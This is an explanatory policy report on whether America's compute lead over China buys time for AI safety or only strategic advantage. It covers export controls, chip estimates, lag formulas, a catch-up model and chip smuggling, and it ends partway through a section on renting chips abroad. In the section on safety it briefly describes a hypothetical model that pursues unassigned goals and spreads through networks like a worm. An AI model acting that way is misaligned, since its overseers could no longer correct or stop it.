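# Does a national lead in AI compute buy time for safety, or only strategic advantage?

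## What a compute lead is, and what is in dispute

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute lead is the leader's usable AI compute divided by the follower's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about nine to one. The leader is the country whose best models are ahead, the follower is the country closest behind it, and the frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date.

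A government whose country has several times as many AI chips as its rival has options that a government with no lead lacks. It could let its companies spend months testing a new model and protecting it against theft, and still have them release it before the rival has anything as good. Or it could encourage them to widen the lead by putting every spare chip into the next model and into running AI across the economy and the armed forces. The dispute is over whether a compute lead makes the first option possible in practice or only helps with the second. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China, though the reasoning would apply to any leader and follower.

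The word "usable" in the definition matters because private companies own most American AI chips and compete with one another. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while the United States could not, in which case a count of chips would overstate the American lead.

### Why compute matters

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its data well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing about 350-million-fold. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips.

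They kept buying because the returns were fairly predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relations between the compute that goes into a model and the size of its errors. The simplest form is L = aC^(−b), where L is the model's error in predicting the next word, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants measured by experiment. Under this law, going from 10 units of compute to 100 cuts the error by the same proportion as going from 1 to 10, which is a good reason to state a lead as a ratio. However, a lower prediction error does not translate neatly into skill at a particular task, and some skills have appeared suddenly as models grew. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so a model's performance does not depend on compute alone.

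Researchers also need chips for experiments. They have to train models to find out whether a new algorithm works, so a laboratory with more compute can test more ideas at once. Parrack argues that as AI systems take over part of the research, extra compute also supplies extra researchers, because each running copy of a model can work on a separate problem.

A large share of a country's AI compute goes to running existing models, which is known as inference, rather than training new ones. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues, but serving a popular model takes thousands. Google estimated that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it spent on machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90 per cent of its own machine-learning workload. These figures are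 old and come from companies with very different businesses.

### Why governments can count chips and withhold them

Developers build AI systems from compute, data, algorithms and the skill of their staff. Governments have a poor record of keeping the last three inside their borders. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are hard to count, and a free country has good reasons not to control where they go.

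A chip, by comparison, is a physical object. Only one user can use it at a time, and whoever holds it can shut others out by disconnecting it. Its speed, memory and communication bandwidth are measurable. Large numbers of chips need large buildings, cooling and a lot of power, so they are hard to hide, although Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined state might put a data centre underground. They also point out that finding a data centre does not reveal which models its owner trains there.

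Production offers another point of control because it runs through very few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs chips that TSMC makes, and in early 2024 Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre AI chips at over 90 per cent. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres, use some themselves and rent the rest to AI developers. New suppliers cannot quickly enter the top of this chain, because the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

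It matters whether a government restricts rented computing, chips or chipmaking equipment. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told *ChinaTalk* in February 2025 that a supplier can cut off rented computing at once, whereas a buyer who owns enough chips can go on making "model after model", and that this holds even more for a country that acquires the chipmaking equipment (Schneider, 2025). Testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tight controls, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues provide some, although several of them worked at OpenAI, another American developer.

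Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that officials correctly saw compute as a bottleneck for frontier research but then, on weaker grounds, treated it as a measure of how dangerous a system is. They give two counterexamples that don't need a frontier data centre. Ukrainian forces run models with a few million parameters on modest hardware, and a dataset of Chinese origin exists for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. This is a serious objection that limits what one can expect of a compute lead, though it does not show that a lead is useless. A lead affects who builds the most capable general models much more than it affects who can build a narrow weapon.

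### What the export controls were for

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or computing services abroad. The American controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022. Sullivan (2022) had explained the thinking behind them a few weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said that the United States had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes the rules, cited the same aim when it briefed the public on the controls on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

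The Bureau set out the rules themselves in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They restricted China's access at several points along the chain:

- Sellers of certain advanced chips, and of computers containing them, needed a licence to supply China.
- So did anyone supplying items for Chinese supercomputers.
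- Suppliers of Chinese factories that made chips above set thresholds needed a licence too, and where the factory had a Chinese owner the Bureau would presume that the answer was no. For logic chips the threshold was the 16 or 14 nanometre generation.
- American citizens and residents could no longer help such factories without permission.

The Bureau's stated reasons were that China was using these chips for advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, for faster military decisions and for human rights abuses. Its reasons did not include giving American developers time to make their own models safe. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that American officials had already concluded in 2022 that having the leading AI companies and the largest stock of data centres at home would strengthen the United States, especially against China. Washington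 has revised the rules repeatedly since, most recently in November 2026, when it restricted chip sales to foreign data centres that supply Chinese firms on a large scale, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

So the controls were first meant to secure a strategic advantage, and the safety argument for them came largely from people other than their sponsors. This history is evidence against the claim that their original purpose was caution. It does not settle what a lead might be useful for now, since a policy can have uses that its first sponsors did not intend.

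### Compute, capability and time

People who say that a country is "ahead in AI" may mean that it has more compute, better models, or time to spare. In practice, a country can have one of these without the others.

In the spring of 2025, the American lead in AI capability was visibly smaller than the American lead in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones on capability within the year, even though China had roughly a tenth of the compute. It explained this by analogy with factories, where a manufacturer with one production line can make as good a product as a competitor with ten, but can't make as many or try out as many new designs. A single training run uses only part of a country's compute, so a follower that concentrates its chips can produce an excellent model and still be unable to offer it to as many users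 or support as many companies working at the frontier. RAND concluded that the American advantage lay in the number of "virtual employees" the country could put to work.

In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise distinguishes a lead in compute from a lead in what it calls model intelligence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. These questions matter because a country may be ahead of a rival at writing software but only level with it at steering drones, and a small margin on a test of models may have no military significance.

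If the leader's best model is a year ahead of the follower's, the leader can't necessarily stop for a year. The follower might catch up or move ahead by the end of that year, especially if it had been learning from the leader's published work or had stolen the model. Any time the leader does have helps safety only if it is used for that purpose. A company that holds a model back for a month and spends the month making it more powerful has used the lead without making anyone safer. To get from a stock of chips to safety research, a country has to turn the chips into better models, keep a large enough lead that it can give some up, and then choose to use that margin for caution.

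### What "safety" covers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names three risks: losing control of AI systems, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. These risks call for different kinds of work.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct or stop it. Sastry and colleagues describe a future model that pursues goals nobody gave it and spreads through computer networks like a worm. They add that this could happen at the developer, before any customer has used the model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that preventing loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

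Misuse means that a person directs the system to do harm, such as breaking into a power grid or designing a pathogen. The developer's safeguards matter here, and so does the security of the model, because a thief who copies the model can run it without those safeguards.

The third sense is the least technical. Even a model that obeys its makers and refuses to help criminals can eliminate jobs, or change how science and government work, faster than laws and institutions adapt. Legislatures, schools and employers would use the extra months as much as laboratories would.

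Whether a hostile government ends up with the most powerful systems is a question of strategic advantage, though writers often treat it as a safety question too. Treating it as safety would settle the dispute by definition, because every gain in power over a rival would then count as a gain in safety.

### The two positions

On the first view, a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Using round numbers, Amodei told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. On this view, export controls help because they widen the lead without requiring American companies to rush. Amodei called the plan a guess, however, and said it might prove futile.

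On the second view, a lead brings only strategic advantage, because a government that sees AI as a contest for power will use any lead it has to compete. President Trump expressed this attitude in his remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari (2026) quotes in *AI slow down* when describing his opposition to a slowdown. Abiri (2025) also argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that technological leads in AI fade within months and that pursuing them serves as a reason to discard safeguards.

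The dispute over chip export controls is easy to confuse with this one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes how Washington is split over them. Anthropic and others want tighter controls and hold that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, is among those who reply that tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance. That disagreement is mainly about how to keep a lead, and someone could take either side while still being unsure whether a lead buys time for safety or only strategic advantage.

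The two views of the lead are also compatible. American companies could hold a new model back for three months of tests and meanwhile run their existing models in offices, laboratories and military staffs, on far more chips than China has. Parrack argues that the United States can go slower at the frontier without losing its advantage because its surplus chips would keep yielding power while the newest models wait. A lead can therefore bring both time and advantage, and the remaining question is when it brings time.

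## How a lead in chips becomes a lead in months

A government deciding how long its companies could spend on testing needs to know its lead in months, but chip statistics are given as shares and ratios. Converting these to months requires several debatable assumptions, and published estimates for the United States and China range from three months to two years.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics preprint from November, distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The capability gap is how much better the leader's best models are than the follower's on a common measure. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving today.

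Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on some test, the follower's scores 150, and the leader passed 150 eight months ago. The capability gap is ten points and the calendar lag is eight months. The catch-up time depends on how fast the follower would move with nobody ahead to learn from, so neither number determines it. If the follower had kept pace entirely through its own research, it would need about eight months. If it had mostly been copying, it might need sixteen, and if it had just opened several large data centres, it might need only four.

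Converting a capability gap into months requires knowing how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. An eight-point gap equals about seven months of progress at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one. A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink by more than half while it stays the same number of points behind, because the frontier has sped up.

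Small differences in score can also hide long lags. In April 2026 Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Both findings can be right, because eight months of progress may add only a few per cent on a test where all the best models score close together.

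### How many chips each country has

Estimates of the American compute lead range from 5 to 1 up to about 14 to 1, and much of the spread comes from differences in what people count.

The lowest figure, 5 to 1, is from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. It expected those shares to hold through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese manufacturing.

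The most commonly quoted figure for the US lead over China in compute is 10 to 1. RAND estimates this ratio, although its own chart gave the United States 77 per cent of total compute and China 12 per cent, which is closer to 6 to 1. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also gives 10 to 1, counting the total number of calculations each country's chips can perform.

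A more recent count gives a higher ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to 1. This leaves out other American owners, which makes it too low, but also smuggled chips and the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which makes it too high. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling approaches the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

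The 11 to 1 figure in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a projection from a study of what the ratio would be if the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. It depends on a policy Anthropic wants, so quoting it as a count of today's chips would be a mistake.

These ratios all compare chips already sold or installed. Additions of new chips indicate how the ratios will change. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, or 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Epoch AI found that the five American companies had raised their share of world compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The lead has probably grown, though the methods differ too much to treat the change from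 5 to 14 as a trend. Ten to one seems a fair round estimate after allowing for rented and smuggled chips.

### How far behind the models are

According to Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated the lag at about four to eight months. Anthropic wrote in May that American models were "at least several months ahead", and called all such estimates uncertain.

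In another comparison that month, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January. People often use this gap to estimate how far China lags, because so many strong open-weight models come from China. But Anthropic observes that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private. If so, China could be closer than the open-weight figure suggests.

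The figures also depend heavily on how the lag is measured, because laboratories release models every few months and progress comes in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure it. Suppose the leader releases models scoring 50 in January and 60 in July, and the follower releases one scoring 55 in October. Matching the follower's model to the leader's weaker one gives a lag of nine months, and matching it to the stronger one gives three. Drawing a smooth line through the leader's scores, the method scaling01 prefers, gives six. The choice of method may partly explain why Epoch AI's eight-point gap corresponds to a lag of four months, when the frontier usually takes seven months to gain eight points.

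In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. The evidence was a ranking by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote. Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less. British and American government institutes then tested the model on hacking tasks. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills.

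A single ranking was not enough to support the claim in the Axios headline. A model can be weeks behind at writing answers that people like and many months behind at breaking into computers. The lag in hacking matters more to a government worried about cyberattacks.

These comparisons also mostly cover publicly available models. A comparison of public models would miss Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. A leader that holds its models back for testing will therefore look closer to its follower than it is.

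### The lag formula

A country with ten times its rival's compute had only as much as its rival has now fairly recently, because its compute has been growing very fast. This is the main reason it isn't many years ahead.

Let R be the compute ratio and g the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year. L years ago the leader had its present compute divided by g^L. The follower has the leader's present compute divided by R. The leader was therefore where the follower is now when g^L = R, and taking logarithms gives

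lag in years = ln R / ln g.

The scaling laws lead to the same formula. If capability rises by an equal step every time compute is multiplied by ten, the capability gap is proportional to ln R and the frontier's yearly progress is proportional to ln g. Dividing the gap by the yearly progress gives a lag of ln R / ln g years, so raising R from 10 to 100 would only double the lag.

A natural starting point for g is the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. With g = 5 and R = 10, the lag is 1.43 years, or 17 months.

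Algorithms also improve, so researchers measure "effective compute", which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a tenfold lead in compute equals a lead of only 10 months. If AI systems sped up research until effective compute grew 100-fold a year, that lead would shrink to 6 months.

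| Compute ratio R | g = 5 | g = 15 | g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 5 to 1 | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 14 to 1 | 20 months | 12 months | 7 months |

Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years implies a g between about 3 and 10. That range is reasonable for chips alone, but too slow once algorithms also improve at the rate assumed here.

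Reaching g = 100 wouldn't require a very unusual speedup. If chips still contributed a factor of five, algorithms would have to improve 20-fold a year instead of threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little under three times today's pace. The AI Futures Project has modelled a far more extreme case, in which AI adds the equivalent of a thousand times as many first-rate researchers. Progress sped up only 25-fold in that model, because the researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments. If only algorithmic progress sped up by that factor, a tenfold compute lead would be worth about one month.

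The capability gap would stay the same even as the lag shrank. With R fixed, two systems a month apart in that world would differ as much as systems ten months apart do at g = 15. A month's lead might still be decisive in a conflict, but it would leave very little time to test anything.

### Where the formula fails

With R = 10, the formula gives a lag of 10 to 17 months, but the average lag Epoch AI has observed is seven months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 if g is 5, and 5 to 1 if g is 15. China is closer behind than its share of the chips would suggest, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong.

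One assumption is that new algorithms reach both countries at the same time. The calculation with g = 15 depends on this, because it treats the ratio of effective compute as equal to the ratio of chips. If the follower got each new algorithm as late as it got everything else, algorithms would drop out of the calculation and the lag would return to 17 months. Relaxing the assumption therefore makes the puzzle worse.

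Another limitation is that the formula measures only the current lag, using the leader's past growth. The lag will change if the two countries' compute grows at different rates from now on. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The ratio between the two countries' compute could therefore grow considerably unless China gets chips in other ways.

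Anthropic argues that a lead in chips also compounds into a lead in algorithms, because laboratories need compute both for experiments and for the models that help with research. This is plausible, and it would mean that assuming a constant R underestimates the lag. But the actual lag is still shorter than the simple formula gives, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that chips are decisive.

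A better explanation for the short lag starts with the choice of R. The formula treats each country as a single developer that puts all its compute into one effort, but neither country works that way.

### Chips spread over many firms

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were each using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI was using 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are loose, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

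The world's companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, so the Chinese share of just over 5 per cent comes to a little over a million. Chinese companies together therefore had about as much AI computing power as Meta's laboratory alone. The United States had perhaps ten times as much as China, but the best-supplied American developer had less than twice as much as all of China.

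Most of the remaining American compute has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta uses its chips to run the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, and about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Frontier developers also need compute to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and running its products.

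But Chinese chips are divided among firms too. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent, so the ratio between the two companies is again five or ten to one. Division among firms shortens the lag only if the follower concentrates its chips more than the leader does.

The AI Futures Project expected that. In its scenario, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and puts 10 of its 15 percentage points of world compute into one national project, while the largest American project has 15 to 20 per cent. The relevant ratio, between the two projects, is then 1.5 to 2. With g = 5, the formula gives a lag of three to five months, close to the three to six months in the scenario. This agreement supports the arithmetic but does not confirm the forecast, which also assumed that China would steal American algorithms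 and finished models.

Pooling could also happen in the United States without any government order. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to go on acquiring compute faster than the industry as a whole. In its deliberately naive illustration, the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute together, quadruple it every year while the world total triples, and hold about 80 per cent within five years. The compute ratio between the two countries' best projects would then move back towards the ratio between their national totals.

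### Learning from the leader

Chinese developers had not pooled their chips when Epoch AI measured the seven-month average lag, so diffusion must explain much of why the lag was so short. Diffusion is progress that a follower makes by learning, copying or stealing from the leader. The AI Futures Project describes algorithmic secrets as leaky. Researchers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it or by reading its papers and technical documentation. Companies also hire each other's staff and ask them what they know. The group credits this leakage with keeping all the big developers in both countries within about a year of one another. Chinese developers can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is known as distillation.

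A follower that depends on diffusion stays only a short time behind while the leader keeps moving. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, and catching up takes longer than the lag would suggest.

The simple formula can show this in an extreme case. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and invents all the new algorithms, which spread at once. With g = 15, the follower is 10 months behind. If the leader then halts all its research, the follower gets no new algorithms and has to make up the tenfold difference with chips alone. That takes 17 months if its supply of chips grows fivefold a year. A real follower would invent some algorithms of its own, which would shorten the wait, but it might also struggle to buy five times as many chips every year.

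In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used this reasoning to estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It put China's lag at four to eight months and judged that much of China's progress came from distillation and American algorithms. The group gave no calculation for the estimate, which appears in a set of policy proposals that it says it spent "the better part of a week" on.

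### Gan's model of catching up

Gan puts the same idea into equations. The model covers a future period that begins when AI can do all of a laboratory's machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have median dates between 2027 and 2030 for a milestone like the one that begins it.

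At any moment the follower advances at the speed

a + δG,

where a is its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model a follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and as its models become better research assistants. Proposition 1, the main result on catching up, holds a constant so that the algebra stays simple. It goes as follows.

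1. Before the halt, the leader is G₀ ahead and the follower keeps pace at the speed a + δG₀. The lag is the distance divided by the speed, G₀ / (a + δG₀).
2. The leader halts. Own research now closes the same amount of the gap every month, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction of whatever remains. The follower slows down as it gets closer.
3. After t months the gap is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt.
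4. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. This is close to 1 when the follower does nearly all its own research, and it rises without limit as diffusion becomes more important.

A six-month lag takes twelve months to close when u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. This puts δ at about 13 per cent a month. Three months after the halt, 59 per cent of the original gap remains. After six months, 31 per cent remains, whereas a follower that had kept its original speed would have caught up. Closing the rest takes another six months. By the end, the follower is moving at about a fifth of its original speed, because its progress now comes only from its own research.

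The twelve months China needs to catch up is an assumption of the model, not a finding. Gan took both that figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then solved for the amount of diffusion that would make them consistent. In the full model, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That share is implied by the two inputs, and nobody has measured it. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what any country can do.

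The implied share also depends heavily on the lag. Keeping the catch-up time at twelve months, Gan finds that diffusion would have to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, but only 58 per cent if it were eight. Both lags are within the AI Futures Project's own range.

Another difficulty is that the model assumes the follower does very little research of its own. The follower would need twelve months only if it did no more research than 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed, so 1.7 per cent of the compute gives about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Going by the chip counts, China's compute is nearer to a tenth of the American total, and a tenth would give about 32 per cent of the speed on the same assumption.

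Gan's own variations show how much this matters. They keep the lag at six months but let the follower do more of its own research and less copying. The follower catches up in 9.1 months if its research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and in 7.6 months at 42 per cent. China's chips are scattered over many firms, and many of them are busy serving customers, but the same is true of American chips, so this does not obviously justify lowering China's figure from a tenth to a sixtieth.

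If China pooled its chips and had half as much compute as the leading American project, it could keep pace through its own research, without any diffusion. Its catch-up time would be six months, the same as its lag. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months. Gan's framework does not cover the theft of a finished AI model, which would close the gap in one step. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state. Within the framework, eight or nine months fits the chip counts better than twelve, as long as China's chips stay scattered and nobody steals the frontier model.

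## What would make a compute lead last

The catch-up time of eight or nine months applies to a follower with about a tenth of the leader's chips. It would shrink if China made many more chips, bought, smuggled or rented them, or copied American models outright. It would also shrink if the United States ran short of electricity or began selling the chips it had been withholding. In late 2026, some of the barriers to these changes looked strong, but others had large gaps.

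### Making chips at home

Chinese factories make too few AI chips to close the gap within the next year or two. Huawei's output could fall from about 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, according to an analysis of company roadmaps that Anthropic cites. Even if Huawei's output grew by half, the ratio would halve if Nvidia's output tripled. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and the United States about 6.89 million. The Hudson Institute also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027.

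Limits on China's access to lithography machines could help a US compute lead last. ASML cannot legally sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, so Chinese factories depend on older deep ultraviolet ones, which use light of a longer wavelength. A factory can still print fine patterns with these by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and ruins more chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) is testimony to a Senate subcommittee that China struggles to make 7-nanometre or more advanced chips at scale. The older machines also need regular servicing, which Anthropic wants the US government to restrict too.

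Memory is another reason. AI processors need data very quickly, so manufacturers mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, right beside the processor. Epoch AI regards the shortage of this memory as the main obstacle to Chinese production, according to a Russian news report, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is developing its own version, but Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* describes its machines as reportedly capable of only a 19-nanometre process. Even if a Chinese factory solved its lithography problem, it could still lack enough memory for its processors.

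However, Chinese production is growing fast. *The Exit*, in the newsletter China AI Dispatch, reports that domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chips rose from low single digits in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei chips that year. But China's top developers still rely primarily on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

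Total compute is a better guide here than market share, because the American controls kept Nvidia's sales down and Huawei's share could rise without many more chips. A forecast by the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur projects that China's AI computing power will rise by 87.9 per cent in 2026 and by an average of about 50 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030. Although *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, in the state newspaper Global Times, presents this as a surge, it is less than a doubling each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year. China's limited chip production is therefore the firmest of the barriers, at least for the next couple of years.

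### Buying chips from Nvidia

In 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of mainland China. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell them to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, one before the Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still could not sell to China. But the Institute for Progress calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, and better than anything Chinese companies could make.

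The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, and now it would judge each application separately. Financial Express (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States.
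- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The government collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

The US government approved about ten buyers for Nvidia's chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But The Indian Express reports that Chinese regulators withheld approval for large imports because they wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong without permission to cross the border. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or for how long.

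The chips in Hong Kong matter less than the argument over them suggests. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, and the Institute for Progress estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. Releasing all 600,000 chips would add about 13 per cent to that total, if it does not already include them. By the lag formula, this would shorten the United States' lead by a month at most. Repeated sales on that scale would shorten it further, and Beijing could start approving them at any time.

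### Smuggling

Smuggling has probably done more than legal sales of the H200 to shrink the lead. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute China had. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

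Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies were known to own lowers the ratio at the end of 2025 from 14 to 1 to about 8 to 1. In the lag formula, that shortens the lag by two and a half months if the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or by four months if it grows fivefold. The range around the median is so wide that the true effect could be half or double this.

Some individual cases are very large. Anthropic cites one in which federal prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China illegally.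 The company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation.

Chinese models may also contain evidence of the chips they were trained on. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published parameters of Chinese models and found numerical patterns that he attributes to Blackwell chips. The patterns appeared in six leading models from four laboratories. Those laboratories could have got Blackwells only by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and the patterns would be the same either way.

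### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not legally buy, because American export law covered chip sales but not remote use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way in Southeast Asia.

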